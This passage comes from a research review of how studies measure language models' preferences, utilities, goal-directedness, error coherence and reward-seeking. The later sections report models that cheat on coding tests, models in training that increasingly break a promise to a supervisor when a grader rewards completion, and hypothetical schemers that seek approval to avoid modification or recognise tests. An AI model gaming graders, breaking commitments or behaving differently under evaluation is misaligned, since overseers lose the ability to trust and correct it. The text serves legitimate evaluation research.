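where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

This fit could have failed, because each outcome must keep the same two numbers in every comparison. The 500 outcomes form 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs, but only about 1,000 numbers can be adjusted. If a model gave one definite answer to each pair, there would be 2¹²⁴⁷⁵⁰ possible sets of answers, of which only about 2³⁷⁶⁷ are consistent with a single ranking. By the measure used earlier for the robot's movements, learning that some single ranking fits every answer would give about 121,000 bits of information.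 Shah's construction could fit all the other sets too, but only by treating "a kayak when the alternative is a horse" as a different outcome from "a kayak when the alternative is $10".

Mazeika and colleagues asked about only some of the pairs, mostly ones that looked close or involved outcomes they had rarely compared. They tested the fit on pairs they had left out of it. If a system answered at random, the fit would predict about half of these choices correctly, and a quarter of all triples of outcomes would form a circle (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A). Accuracy rose steadily with model size, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of triples formed a circle. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven newer models with four sets of outcomes each. The 28 fits predicted between 89% and 100% of the held-out choices, averaging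 94%.

The utilities also passed some tests that go beyond a ranking. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its prizes, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires. Larger models also tended to value a situation according to what it was likely to lead to. This pattern disappeared when Mazeika and colleagues made the likelihoods unrealistic, so that working hard reduced the chance of promotion, which suggests that the method does not produce the pattern regardless of the data.

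Predictions were less accurate when the models could answer freely. Asked which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum, for example, the largest models named the one with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. A random pick from ten paintings would match it 10% of the time, so predictions from the utilities were much better than chance, but they were wrong for more than a third of these answers.

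Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". The evidence supports this if having a value system means that a short list of numbers predicts a model's answers to many similar questions. It doesn't follow that the model would act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. The list also covers only the outcomes used to fit it. Mazeika and colleagues also estimated utilities from a model's internal activity. Such estimates could extend to new outcomes, but they would still be estimates of how the model answers this kind of question.

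### Forced choices and neutral answers

One of the best-known results of *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries. GPT-4o again ranked the countries unequally when a four-point scale forced it to favour one, but it chose "no preference" for every pair when a five-point scale included that option.

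A utility function fits either set of answers, but the two sets give different utilities and so different predictions about whom the model would favour. Khan and colleagues think the unequal ranking is largely a product of forcing a choice. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that the same model may deny such preferences if asked outright, and they think the forced choices reveal a hidden bias. Both views fit the data. A model could have learned to give the neutral answer because people approve of it, or it could have no basis for a forced choice and be influenced by irrelevant associations.

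Khan and colleagues also gave five leading models 180 survey questions and varied only the format. Reversing the order of the possible answers, or asking for an answer's number instead of its text, often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between people in 15 countries. A system that answered at random would show almost no average shift, so the models were responding systematically to the format. In another test, the models compared job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone. Asking the models to explain their ratings before giving them significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions.

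This seems to conflict with *Utility Engineering*, which found very similar utilities across seven languages, different option labels, typing errors and long stretches of unrelated computer code. But those checks all forced a choice between two outcomes. The utilities may well be stable within that format and change outside it, as they did when GPT-4o could answer "no preference".

The order of the options also affects some answers. When a comparison is close, GPT-4o tends to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to pick "B", whichever outcome has that letter. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a learned way of expressing indifference. As evidence, they report that the fitted utilities predict held-out choices much better after averaging the answers from both orders, which turns "always A" into 50–50. However, averaging would also improve the predictions if picking "A" were a meaningless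 habit, because it would cancel the habit, so the improvement justifies averaging but doesn't show that the models are expressing indifference.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models rank countries differently depending on the setting in which they are deployed. It then fitted utilities for 50 outcomes separately in each setting to test whether rankings and rates of exchange remain stable. If a model's ranking depends on its setting, a utility function fitted in one setting may describe the model only in that setting, much as an interpretation of one conversation may describe only a character in it.

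Some of the variation may come from mistakes in carrying out a preference. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models personas with specified priorities, then fits both the priorities they act on and their imperfections as decision-makers. Models reproduced the broad priorities more reliably than the exact balance between them. Letting the fitted priorities differ from the instructions improved predictions of held-out choices, although the improvement was smaller after allowing for imperfect decisions. Fitted priorities and decision-making imperfections therefore both help with prediction, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that the division between them still depends on the form that the researchers assume for each.

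### Will a model work harder for what it prefers?

If a model values an outcome, the prospect of that outcome might improve its work. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. The model wrote one version for an outcome from the top third of its own fitted ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models then judged which version was better, without seeing what the sponsor had offered. If the outcome made no difference to the work, each version would win half the time.

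| Difference between the two prompts | Win rate of the side expected to be better | Clear effects among 28 combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Plea for effort or none | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |

The first row comes from 8,400 pairs of texts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%. The second row shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognise it, which rules out two easy explanations for the lack of an effect. The models did take account of the sponsor. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause.

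The fitted utilities very accurately predicted forced choices between these outcomes. A defender of the utilities could say that the outcomes were still too similar to affect a model's work. In three of the four sets, every outcome saved lives, with one set varying nationality, another religion and the third species. But if so, accurate predictions of forced choices don't show how strong a model's preferences are.

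The experiment tests only one way a preference might show. A model might write equally well for any sponsor and still favour some outcomes when deciding what to do. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' advice about donations followed their measured preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Fitted utilities may therefore predict recommendations better than effort. Recommendations are also more like the questions researchers used to fit the utilities.

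### Full use of ability

Another approach gives the model a goal and measures how much of its ability it uses to achieve it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define the score as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result).

A random chooser scores 0 and a model that makes full use of its ability scores 1, even if that ability is modest. This score separates motivation from skill, which MacDermott's score isn't designed to do. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would give an average height of 15 cm, and full use of the model's ability would give 18 cm. If the model builds towers of 17 cm, it scores 2/3.

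Everitt, Shah and colleagues estimated a model's ability by testing each part of a task separately. In the tower task, each measurement of a block is off by about 10%, so a careful builder measures every block several times. All eight models took fewer measurements per block when building something than when their only task was to estimate a height. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close on every task.

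The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness across four tasks that involved measuring, planning and building. This order also largely matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. The ranking should have changed from task to task if goal-directedness were not a stable trait, so this is fairly good evidence of a general trait, at least among tasks with toy blocks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed far below its ability.

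The score measures only how strongly a model pursues the goal stated in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may also have trained models to keep answers short or finish quickly, which would compete with careful measurement. A low score could therefore come from a model with weak goals or from one that strongly pursues a different goal, which is the kind of model that arguments about AI risk are concerned with.

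### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model that pursues the wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake repeatedly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for this by giving models each question at least 30 times and dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. A model's *error-incoherence* is the share of its error that comes from variance. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0%. With squared errors, one that picks at random among four options scores 50%.

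Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning. The greater difficulty of those questions could have explained this, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Sonnet 4, for example, gave a different response nearly every time it was asked a question about being disconnected.

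Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. So the results don't support a simple claim that coherence rises or falls with capability. Hägele and colleagues nevertheless expect advanced AI to fail more often through unpredictable accidents than through steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

This prediction depends partly on the measure. Suppose a program passes a test on 90% of attempts. Its average squared error is 0.1, of which 0.01 is bias² and 0.09 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 90%. On any single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. A model that deliberately failed one attempt in ten would also score 90%, so its errors would look incoherent. A low score wouldn't show that a model has a goal either, since someone who always forgets to carry the one makes consistent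 mistakes.

Hägele and colleagues also had to use tasks with a known correct answer, and they believe the training objectives for these tasks were close to what the developers intended. They worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve. They expect incoherence partly because systems that optimise a fixed objective are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems. This argument has the same weakness as the strict counting argument for scheming.

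### Separating the grader from the user

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that success on a task becomes weaker evidence of good aims as models improve, because a capable model with other aims may behave well when doing so serves them. One such aim is to score highly with the *grader*, the automated process that rates a model's answers in training. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model with this aim behaves just like one that aims to help users.

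In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these aims by changing what models believe. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones, and the other learned the reverse. If the copies then write code that follows the grader's supposed preference, the model is a *reward-seeker* to that extent. The copies don't differ if the model ignores both parties or picks at random, and they differ in the opposite direction if it sides with users.

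An earlier version of the test failed because it described only one party's preference. Models inferred that the other parties would agree, so models that wanted to please different parties behaved alike. Højmark and colleagues also decided against simply stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise this as a test and choose what it thinks the testers want to see.

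They checked the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The test nearly always identified the right party. The exception was the version trained to please users, which seemed to side slightly with the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They also tested a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests. Its average difference in favour of the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original gpt-oss-120b.

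Højmark and colleagues then applied the test to four stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run trained only capabilities, with no safety training. Later versions followed the grader's preference on coding style more often. In another test, a model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed it to finish its task. The documents described the grader as rewarding either completion or honesty, and OpenAI's leadership as wanting the other.

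| Stage of training | Breaks promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Growing sensitivity to the grader explains these results better than a general improvement in learning from documents. A general improvement should also have strengthened later versions' response to documents that set users against OpenAI's leadership without mentioning the grader, but that response changed comparatively little. The experiment is the strongest evidence so far that training can produce something like a goal, because it identified a particular goal and could have identified a different one or none.

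This evidence still comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They also assume that the documents changed only the intended beliefs. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because the documents needed a lot of adjustment before the method worked reliably, and future models might detect that someone had altered their beliefs.

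The method partly answers Shah's objection about new situations, because it creates a conflict that ordinary training hides. But the model always has a grader to please. A model that values approval for its own sake and a schemer that seeks approval to avoid being modified could get the same score. If neither expected to be graded again, the schemer would have no further reason to behave well, and the score doesn't indicate what the first model would do.
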